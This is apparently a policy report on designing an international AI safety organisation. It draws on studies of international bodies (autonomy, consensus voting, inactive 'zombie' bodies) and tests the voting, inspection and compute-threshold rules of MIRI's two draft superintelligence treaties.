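The other source is alliances with outside groups that do real work with the organisation, share its aims and have resources of their own. The WFP relies on about 1,250 charities and other non-governmental groups to distribute food. When the United States opposed buying food close to where people needed it, charities such as CARE and Save the Children lobbied in Washington to change that position.

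An AI safety body's richest potential allies are the companies it would regulate. Lall's index gives points for partners that cooperate closely, work in the same field and region, and spend much more than the organisation does. A body allied with the largest AI developers could therefore get the maximum score, even if those developers wanted weaker rules. Their donations would also raise its autonomy score, because the money would not come from states. A designer who only tried to maximise the score could invite capture by industry.

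The body's better allies would be groups that lose something if it fails, such as hospitals and insurers that rely on its certificates, universities that help develop its tests, and campaign groups. They have less money than the developers, but some could lobby effectively in Washington or European capitals. They would have far less room to lobby in Beijing, so alliances would protect the body less well there. The body would probably have some real autonomy in choosing tests and publishing results, but much less when it tried to restrict a leading power's companies.

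### How far to trust the study

The sample covers only fifty-three organisations at one point in time, and more than three-quarters of them work in development, education, the environment, humanitarian aid or public health. Governments have stronger reasons to control a body that inspects their most valuable companies than one that vaccinates children. Autonomy might benefit an AI inspectorate just as much, but states would probably allow less of it.

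The ratings come from donor governments, which may prefer organisations that serve their interests. Lall replies that the five governments' ratings agree fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.49. The ratings also have an average correlation of 0.44 with a separate set of surveys that includes opinions from developing countries. But all five governments used those surveys as one of their sources, which accounts for some of the agreement.

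The survey of autonomy has a similar weakness. The heads of the organisations answered it between September 2013 and January 2015, mostly after the ratings had come out. A head whose organisation had just received a good review might be more willing to say the staff were in charge.

Good performance could also lead to autonomy, if governments give successful organisations more freedom. Lall tests for this with instrumental variables, predicting each organisation's autonomy from the technical complexity of its work and then checking whether organisations with higher predicted autonomy have better ratings. They do, and better ratings are unlikely to be the cause, because a good rating can hardly make an organisation's work more technical.

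However, this method works only if complexity affects ratings solely through autonomy. That is doubtful, because one measure of complexity is how many senior managers have relevant qualifications, and qualified managers may do better work. Lall acknowledges that nobody can verify the assumption and advises caution. The 2023 book finds the same contrast between autonomy in practice and autonomy on paper, and tries to separate cause from effect by jointly estimating how autonomy and performance affect each other.

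Sommerer and colleagues, whose findings were less favourable to delegation, counted decisions, whereas Lall used ratings of results. There is strong evidence that written rules often fail to describe practice, and weaker evidence that autonomy causes success, although that explanation is plausible.

### Voting rules that members do not use

The most common way international bodies depart from their charters is probably by avoiding votes. The UN Charter does not mention consensus as a way for the General Assembly to decide, yet the Assembly adopts about three-quarters of its resolutions without a vote, according to *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations* (Lockwood Payton, 2010). The World Trade Organization's rules allow a majority vote if consensus fails, but its members hardly ever hold one.

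Drafters have also been writing consensus into more charters. *What Consensus?* (Gould, 2016) examined the rules of 219 organisations. Consensus was the main rule in 27 per cent of those founded between 1945 and 1989, and in 60 per cent of those founded between 1990 and 2012. These figures cover only written rules, so they leave out bodies like the General Assembly that adopted consensus without changing their charter.

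"Consensus" can mean different things in different international bodies. In the Organization of the Black Sea Economic Cooperation, a single objection prevents consensus. The International Renewable Energy Agency can declare consensus on matters of substance with up to two members objecting. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the chair looks for a position whose supporters hold enough votes to win, so members' voting shares matter even when no vote is held. An AI treaty that says only "by consensus" would leave its members to dispute which of these rules applies.

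Rules that allow a vote when consensus fails can also be hard to use. At the UN conference on the law of the sea, delegates could vote on a proposal only after deciding, by a two-thirds majority, that they had exhausted all efforts at consensus. Slightly more than a third of them could therefore prevent a vote on a proposal that most supported. A fixed deadline, like Intelsat's 60 days, would avoid this problem.

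### Informal control by powerful members

Strong states can often use consensus rules better than weak ones, even though the rules seem to give every state the same power. Gould discusses work by the legal scholar Richard Steinberg, who argues that world trade talks have "invisible weighted voting". While seeking consensus, powerful governments learn exactly what the others will accept. They can then put together a deal that suits them and still has everyone's formal consent.

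Gould finds that Steinberg's own cases support this only partly. The Uruguay Round ended closer to what the United States and Europe wanted, but the Tokyo Round of the 1970s was more favourable to developing countries. Powerful states have an advantage when decisions are made by consensus, but they don't always get their way.

The political scientist Randall Stone makes a similar argument about the IMF. The United States had only about 17 per cent of the votes, but it could influence management informally in the cases that mattered most to it. Other governments tolerated this as long as it did not harm them too much. Temporary members of the Security Council had easier access to IMF loans, which fits this account.

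A powerful state may refuse to join an AI body unless it has some informal control. The body could hardly forbid its members to talk in private, but it could require the chair to publish successive drafts and name the governments that asked for each major change. Governments would still find ways to apply pressure, but they would have to be more careful about what they asked for.

### Organisations that survive without working

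Some bodies keep their offices, staff and meetings but achieve very little. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, sorted 70 international economic organisations by whether they met and whether their members traded as much as would be expected from the size of their economies and the distances between them. About 52 per cent were alive, 38 per cent were "zombies" that carried on without making progress, and 10 per cent were effectively dead.

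Gray found that organisations were more likely to be alive if their staff had real authority and their headquarters was in a city where qualified people wanted to live. Gray measured a city's appeal by the hardship pay that the US State Department gives employees posted there. The Caribbean Community, for instance, put its secretariat in Georgetown partly to honour Guyana's prime minister. Guyana was relatively prosperous then, but conditions later deteriorated, and a 2012 review found that the secretariat struggled to fill senior posts.

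These measures are rough. Countries may trade little because they produce similar goods, however good their organisation is, and a city with high hardship pay may be in a region where any cooperation is difficult. But the study supports Lall's finding about autonomy in practice, using a different sample and measure of success. Location would also matter for an AI body. WAICO should be able to find engineers in Shanghai, although many local candidates will have worked for Chinese developers.

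An inactive body can still be useful. Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, points out that a dormant organisation preserves legal authority, experience and contacts at relatively low cost. For example, the United States created the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation in 1948 to help administer the Marshall Plan. By the late 1950s the aid had ended and the organisation was producing much less, but its members kept meeting. In 1961 they turned it into the OECD, with a new mandate.

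An AI body that becomes inactive may be worth keeping, as long as its members don't assume it is protecting them. If an inspectorate cannot carry out inspections, it should say so publicly, because governments may otherwise relax other precautions in the belief that someone is checking.

### If rivalry is the real obstacle

Another objection is that focusing on rules and staff misses the main problem. If the United States and China each believe they must win the race to build advanced AI, neither will accept limits, however well drafted. Gray argues more generally that institutional redesign cannot substitute for political authorisation. According to GGI's *The UN80 Initiative as a Productive Failure* (2026), the UN's current reform programme has been failing partly because its planners did not openly take members' interests and geopolitics into account.

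The IAEA had both Cold War superpowers as members, but it is a weaker counterexample than that suggests. Its inspections mainly checked that other countries were not building bombs, which was in both superpowers' interest, whereas an AI agreement would have to restrain the two leading powers themselves. Morse (2025) discusses the IAEA as a model for AI and warns that people who copy well-known institutions can overlook such differences in states' incentives.

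How much institutional design can help depends on why rivals refuse to agree. Suppose a government would gain 10 if both sides kept to a limit, but lose 20 if it kept to the limit while its rival secretly broke it. With no agreement, it gets 0. If it thinks the rival is 50 per cent likely to cheat, it expects to lose 5 by agreeing (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20), so it refuses. If inspections reduce that chance to 20 per cent, it expects to gain 4. Better verification can therefore persuade a government to agree when mistrust is what holds it back.

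If the government is instead confident of winning the race, even a limit both sides kept would leave it worse off by 5. No inspection system could make that limit attractive. Only a change in the government's beliefs or interests could, for instance after a serious accident or if the rival caught up. The objection from geopolitics is right about this case, but nobody can be sure which case describes the United States and China now, and their positions could change within a few months.

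Designers can still prepare for such a change. A body could agree on definitions, train inspectors and test monitoring equipment before the rivals accept any limit. This might save a year or more once the rivals were ready, and it would cost little compared with the AI industry's spending. The body could also publish what it knows about incidents and risks without either rival's permission.

The founding agreement can also limit the damage if a powerful member leaves. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* that the departure of a region's dominant state can prompt reform or be followed by countries rejoining. An AI body would be more likely to last that long if members had to give a year's notice before leaving, and had to keep accepting inspections and paying dues during that year. A government could ignore the notice period, but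 other members would at least have a clear warning.

### Signs to check in a draft or a young organisation

Lall and Gray suggest several signs that outsiders can check without access to private negotiations. The table adapts them to AI and adds a few based on the problems above.

| Question | What to look for in a draft | What to look for in the first two years |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the proposals? | The staff can put a proposal on the agenda without a committee's permission | Some adopted decisions began as staff proposals, and delegates did not rewrite them all |
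| Can members really vote? | A definition of consensus, and a date after which any member can call a vote | The council has voted at least once on a disputed matter |
| Can the staff do the work? | Competitive pay, and hiring by skill instead of nationality | Senior managers have tested or built AI systems, and few technical posts are vacant |
| Who would defend the body? | A right to work with universities and other outside groups | Partners do real work and would not gain from weaker rules |
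| Could one funder stop it? | A cap on any member's share, and a reserve | Members pay on time, and no single late payment interrupts inspections |
| Does it produce anything? | Named tasks with deadlines | Tests, reports or inspections keep pace with the number of meetings |
| Can it displease a powerful member? | Findings go out without that member's consent | It has published at least one finding that a major funder disliked |

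The last question is probably the most revealing, because a body can do well on all the others while avoiding every subject that matters to its strongest members. A single bad answer to another question may mean little. A council that has never voted may have had nothing serious to disagree about, and a new body may meet many times before anything tests its rules. Gray recommends comparing an organisation with its own past over several periods. For an AI body, these could be quarters instead of years.

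Members can come to treat early habits as the real rules, and Sommerer and colleagues' results suggest that majority voting helps most where members are used to it. The first chair of an AI council should therefore call a vote early on, over a minor dispute in which the losing side gives up little.

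## Testing two draft AI treaties

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, believes that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. It has published two draft treaties to ban superintelligence, with voting rules detailed enough to test. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, released in September 2025, would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA). The second draft, by Scher and colleagues, followed in November and replaces the agency with a coalition led by the United States and China.

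Both drafts ban any training run above 10^24 arithmetic operations and require states to report runs above 10^22. Under Belfield's plan, only runs above 10^26 would get special attention. The drafts would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 for all 16 in 2025) to be moved to a monitored site. Both restrict research that would make training more efficient.

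| | ISIA, September 2025 | Coalition, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly | All parties, with one vote each, at least once a year | None |
| Executive Council | 15 members: the Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected for two years | The United States and China at first |
| Quorum | Two-thirds, or ten members | No rule |
| Ordinary decisions | Simple majority | Consensus |
| Technical staff | A secretariat under a Director-General | A technical body under a Director-General, whose decisions each council member can veto |
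| Emergency changes | The Director-General can change thresholds for 30 days | The same |
| Regular budget | All parties pay, on a scale derived from the UN's | Council members pay, on a scale they set themselves |
| Amendments | Every party must accept | The council decides alone, by consensus |

The November draft is still the current version. It appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, and MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, has the same voting rules. The MIRI team's blog listed no newer draft as of September 2026.

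Scher and colleagues wanted the council to reflect the lead of the United States and China in AI. They also argue that an agreement is easier to change when fewer states have to consent. They cite the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow among their precedents for this structure, whereas the September agency looks more like the OPCW or the IAEA. MIRI offers its drafts as a starting point and admits in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* that its staff are not policy experts and may have made "some foolish mistakes".

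### How quickly a training limit goes out of date

If training efficiency improves r-fold a year, a limit on computing power that was right t years ago is now r^t times too high. At 3-fold a year, a nine-month delay in updating the limit leaves it 3^0.75, or about 2.3, times too high.

Estimates of the rate differ widely. Scher and colleagues use threefold a year, based on historical trends. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study from December 2025, estimates it at about sixfold. The MIRI team suggested in a post that same month that "catch-up" progress, the fall in the computing power needed to match an existing model, might be as fast as 60-fold a year.

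| Delay | 3-fold a year | 6-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days (the emergency power in both drafts) | 1.09 times too high | 1.16 times | 1.4 times |
| 9 months (three bodies in sequence, each meeting every six months) | 2.3 times | 3.8 times | 22 times |
| 15 months (Iran's nuclear file, from finding to sanctions) | 3.9 times | 9.4 times | 167 times |
| 18 months (a fast amendment to the ship safety treaty) | 5.2 times | 15 times | 465 times |

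The research ban in both drafts should slow this progress. If the ban cut the rate to 1.2-fold a year, a nine-month delay would make the limit only about 15 per cent too high. But gains can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed 7.2-fold on its own.

The drafts' own limit has also become less strict in effect as algorithms have improved. Scher and colleagues based it on the algorithms of mid-2025 and set it slightly below the 3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. If algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, the limit would have been 4.3 times too high by December 2026, sixteen months later. A developer could then train a model better than DeepSeek-V3 while staying within the limit.

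MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues for conservative limits and lists progress before the agreement takes effect as one consideration. But the drafts contain no formula for updating the FLOP threshold on the day they enter into force. After two years of negotiations, the threshold would be nine times too high at the slowest of the three rates.

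### First test: lowering the limit

Suppose the agreement is in force, and staff reviewing a declared training run discover a method that needs 7.2 times less computing power. To keep the limit as strict as before, someone must lower it from 10^24 operations to about 1.4 × 10^23.

The limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall as well. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s need around a week for 10^22 operations, so 10^24 would take about two years. With the new method, the same unmonitored chips could produce an equally capable model in 14 weeks. Thirty days is too short for such a run, but nine months would be enough for two and most of a third.

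Under the September draft, the change would go through these steps:

1. The Director-General lowers both limits at once, without a vote. The only condition is that waiting would pose a security risk.
2. The council considers whether to keep the change, and has 24 hours to look for consensus.
3. If it finds none, it votes. Ten members make a quorum, and if all ten vote, six votes are enough. The draft counts only members "present and voting", so abstentions lower the number further.
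4. If the council has not approved the change by day 30, the old limits return.

This is very fast by the standards of international organisations, and no single state can block it. If all fifteen members vote, opponents need eight votes to defeat the change. If only ten vote, they need five, because a tie defeats it. Opponents could also deny the council its quorum if six members stayed away, so the five permanent members would need only one elected member to join them. The draft does not require the chair to call a meeting before day 30, and it is unclear when the 24 hours begin.

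The November draft includes the same emergency power, but a change lasts beyond 30 days only if both the United States and China approve it. Either can end it by objecting, and probably by not answering. A government could also claim the right to cancel an emergency change on its first day, because each member may veto the technical body's decisions and the veto clause makes no exception for emergency changes.

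The rules for ordinary changes are just as uncertain. Article III lets the technical body propose them, whereas Article XIV lets it make them, subject to a veto. If Article XIV prevails and both governments keep silent, an ordinary change stands but an emergency change lapses. A careful Director-General would therefore also file every emergency change as an ordinary one.

A council of two has fewer states to consult, as Scher and colleagues intended, but it isn't necessarily more likely to agree. If each member has a 60 per cent chance of voting yes, as assumed earlier, a council of fifteen deciding by simple majority approves a change 79 per cent of the time, while a council of two with vetoes approves it 36 per cent of the time. If the council of two rejected the change and then negotiated for nine months, ordinary progress at 3-fold a year would raise the error in the limit from a factor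 of 7.2 to about 16.

Both drafts would benefit from reversing the default rule, so that a tighter limit stays in force until the council votes to lift it. But one official's error would then be harder to undo, particularly under the November draft, where either power could keep the limit in place. Neither draft currently stops the Director-General from reissuing a lapsed order every 30 days. Reissuing orders this way might solve the problem in practice, but governments would soon object.

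### Second test: inspecting a powerful member

Suppose a whistleblower tells China that several thousand undeclared chips in an American data centre are running a banned training project. Under both drafts, staff or inspectors routinely monitor declared sites, so China would have to request a challenge inspection to check for undeclared chips. Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure on the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the two differ greatly.

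| | September draft | November draft | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the council does nothing | No inspection | No inspection | The inspection goes ahead |
| Votes | 6 or 8 to approve with ten members present, depending on the reading | Both members must approve | 31 of 41 to stop it |
| Time for the council to decide | No deadline | No deadline | 12 hours |
| Access | Within 24 hours of the agency's call | Within 24 hours of the council's call | Within 108 hours of the inspectors' landing |
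| Choice of inspectors | Accuser and accused must both approve them | The same | The Director-General chooses from a list that states have already accepted |

Under the September draft, inspectors could enter a site about two days after the council took up the request, with one day to seek consensus and one for access. During the second day, officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. This timetable would suit AI much better than the one for chemical weapons.

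The number of votes needed to approve the inspection depends on what "majority" means. Article III requires a majority without specifying of whom, while Article X requires "a majority of the Executive Council". With ten members present, six votes would be enough if the council counts only those voting, but eight would be needed if the majority is of all fifteen members. In that case, three of the ten could block the inspection by abstaining.

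The United States has only one vote and no veto, although nothing bars it from voting on its own case. It could still delay the inspection by rejecting the proposed inspectors. The agency and the parties are supposed to maintain lists of approved people, but the draft has no rule for when the accused state rejects everyone on them.

Under the November draft, the request would fail if the United States objected. The council approves inspections by consensus, so each of the two leading AI powers could block an inspection of itself or an ally. Other parties may request inspections but cannot vote on them.

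Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by relying on each power's own intelligence services. The technical body must pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to both governments. Parties may not interfere with each other's satellites and must offer asylum to whistleblowers. These sources could probably reveal a large hidden data centre by its construction and power use, but they would be much less reliable for establishing what the chips were computing.

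Arms control offers a better compromise between rivals. New START, a nuclear treaty that Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, let the United States and Russia each inspect the other's declared bases up to 18 times a year, with no vote before each visit. The MIRI drafts already cap inspections at 20 a year in any party's territory. Turning that cap into a quota could let each power demand up to 20 inspections a year in the other's territory without its consent. Both would have to accept these inspections at undeclared sites too, which goes further than New START did.

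### After a refusal

China could next start the dispute procedure. The accused government must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the chemical weapons treaty allows. The council can then find a violation, call for sanctions or require the state to give up hardware. These decisions require a majority under the September draft but consensus under the November draft, which means the United States would have to agree to any decision against itself.

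Both drafts also let a party act alone if it has credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence. Except in an emergency, it should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. After that, it may sabotage the project, seize chips or, as a last resort, carry out military strikes. The other parties promise not to retaliate. The council reviews the action afterwards, but under the November draft an attacker with a seat could veto a finding that its strike was unjustified.

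Scher and colleagues hope that short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling before using force. Yet their consensus rule makes a ruling against the United States or China practically impossible. A government that believed its rival was cheating would have to choose between doing nothing and acting alone.

Precedents for such action include Stuxnet, a cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Unlike Iran, the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so the promise not to retaliate would be very hard to rely on in a war between them.

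### Who could capture each body

The main danger in the September draft is that someone wins over a few council members. Six votes can be enough to pass a decision at the minimum quorum of ten. Ten of the seats rotate, much like the Security Council seats whose holders received extra American aid. If only ten members attended, the five permanent members would need just one elected member to pass a decision. The ten elected members could also form a quorum by themselves, and six of them could change the training limit with no permanent member present.

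The September draft also makes it harder to grant an exemption from the limit than to raise the limit for everyone. Allowing a larger run for medical research, for example, takes a two-thirds vote of the council, but a simple majority can raise the limit if the Director-General proposes it. A group with eight votes that failed to get an exemption for its companies could press the Director-General to propose a higher limit. Both decisions should require a two-thirds vote.

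Developers could also benefit if the agency fails to respond. Under MIRI's September text, a reported training run below the ban's threshold counts as approved if the agency has not answered within 30 days. The agency can extend this period as often as it likes, so runs would be approved by default only if it had too few staff to send the extension notices. A developer or government that wanted more approvals might therefore lobby for a smaller agency budget.

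In the November draft, two states hold the power by design. They appoint the Director-General, pay for the technical body and can amend the whole agreement on their own. They could even exempt themselves from the training limit. The council may invite other parties to its debates, but they cannot vote. A party that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. After it leaves, the draft still permits force against it if it works towards superintelligence.

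Adding council members would make the November body more representative, but each new member would get a veto. If each member independently had a 90 per cent chance of approving a decision, the chance of consensus would fall from 81 per cent with two members to 59 per cent with five. The coalition could avoid this by giving new members votes without vetoes.

Under both drafts, the Director-General is vulnerable to pressure because they need the council's approval for a second and final four-year term. In the November version, either power could refuse to renew the term, which gives the Director-General a reason to avoid offending either of them. If the two powers could not agree on a successor, there would be no acting head to use the emergency power.

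### Whether the great powers would join

A great power has reason to refuse a body in which six smaller states could order an inspection of its data centres. In 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority over dangerous nuclear activities, with no veto to protect states that broke the rules. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, objecting both to the loss of the veto and to the United States keeping its bombs until the controls were working.

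Great powers have sometimes joined bodies in which they have no veto. The United States, Russia and China all belong to the OPCW, where none of them can block a council decision alone. But the 1998 American law that implements the chemical weapons treaty lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. Scher and colleagues cite this law as a precedent for regulating private companies. Congress would probably want a similar exception for AI, which is worth far more to the United States than chemical weapons were.

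MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that rivals cooperate when a common threat is serious enough. Its examples include the Western Allies and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, who suspended their civil war to fight Japan. It concedes that the threat from superintelligence may seem less clear and is not external in the way a hostile state is.

The wartime allies faced armies that had already attacked, whereas an AI agreement would require governments to stop some of their own most valuable projects. The wartime alliances also left governments largely in command of their own forces. The alliances are therefore better evidence for the November draft's vetoes than for the September draft's majority votes.

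China might also sign a treaty and not carry it out. A MIRI memo, updated in October 2026, collects statements showing that China has been willing to engage on AI governance since at least 2017, but this willingness falls well short of accepting foreign inspectors. WAICO, the organisation China founded, has no inspection powers.

*Local detours on a narrow path* concluded that another treaty proposal, from the campaign group ControlAI, would probably struggle in China because it is based on a mistaken view of how one-party systems work. There is a similar doubt about MIRI's whistleblower clauses, which require governments to protect citizens who report secret state projects to foreigners. The Chinese government would be unlikely to honour this requirement, and the US government might also prosecute an engineer who revealed a classified programme.

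MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the whole agreement at once. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and would begin tracking their own chips. They would then set up secure lines between officials, notify each other of major training runs, and test inspection methods together before accepting any limits. These early steps seem the most realistic part of the plan. They would also show whether the two governments answer each other's requests on time, before a training limit depends on their doing so.

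The great powers would probably reject the September draft as written because of its inspection rule. The November draft is more likely to attract them, but it is weakest when one of them is suspected of a violation.

### Coordination inside and outside the agreement

The September agency would set technical limits, monitor chips and judge violations itself, so most cases would avoid the long handovers that delayed action on Iran. The drawback is that the same organisation would write detailed rules and decide whether states had broken them. The agency's annual assembly could also cause delays, because it must approve changes to the annexes, which would contain many of the technical definitions. A change that missed one yearly meeting would wait for the next unless the assembly held a special session.

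Under the November draft, the technical body coordinates inspections, but the United States and China each reach their own conclusions. Scher and colleagues see this as useful redundancy, since neither power would trust a shared inspectorate alone. The arrangement works well when both interpret the evidence the same way. If they disagree, no neutral panel can decide between them, and the other parties will have to guess whom to believe.

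States outside the agreement are a further problem. MIRI argues that a coalition could succeed without worldwide membership if it controlled advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing. A coalition that included the United States, China and the main chip-producing countries could put great pressure on everyone else, but the September treaty might come into force without any of them because no article specifies how many ratifications it needs or from which countries.

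China's commitments could also conflict with each other. The drafts forbid parties from publishing banned research, while WAICO supports open-source AI. A Chinese laboratory might break the superintelligence agreement by releasing an efficient training method through WAICO. The agreement would need a clause giving its research rules priority, and China would have to get WAICO to accept it.

### Clauses that need rewriting

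Several other gaps would cause trouble as soon as a real case arose.

| Gap or contradiction | Why it matters | A possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| The September draft reserves council seats for five named powers, even if they have not joined | A non-party could vote on rules that do not bind it, or an empty seat could make the quorum harder to reach | Only parties may sit, and the quorum counts filled seats |
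| In the November paper, the overview requires approval for medium-sized runs, but the notes on Article IV describe reporting without approval | A developer would not know whether it could start | State in Article IV who must approve, and by when |
| The September draft makes a state halt any run it discovers above the limit, but does not mention runs that were legal when they began | Developers could rush to start runs before an expected change | State that the halt applies to these runs too, until the staff have reviewed them |
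| The first deadline for moving chips to monitored sites is 120 days, with none for chips that a lower limit newly covers | The limit could change in a day while the chips stayed unmonitored for months | Set a short deadline, and require owners to report newly covered chips at once |
| One September clause leaves it to "AIAI", an undefined body, to verify that a threat has ended | Military action is supposed to stop after that verification | Name the agency, and set a deadline for its answer |

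The doubt about runs already under way is probably the most urgent. Under the September text, a run that a state has halted for exceeding the limit may resume only with the agency's approval. A developer that expected a lower limit would have a strong reason to begin its largest permitted run the day before the change, and could then argue that the halt was meant only for runs that broke the rules from the start. The agency can also pause a declared run if monitoring shows worrying capabilities or behaviour, but a sudden gain in efficiency might make the run dangerous before any such signs appeared.
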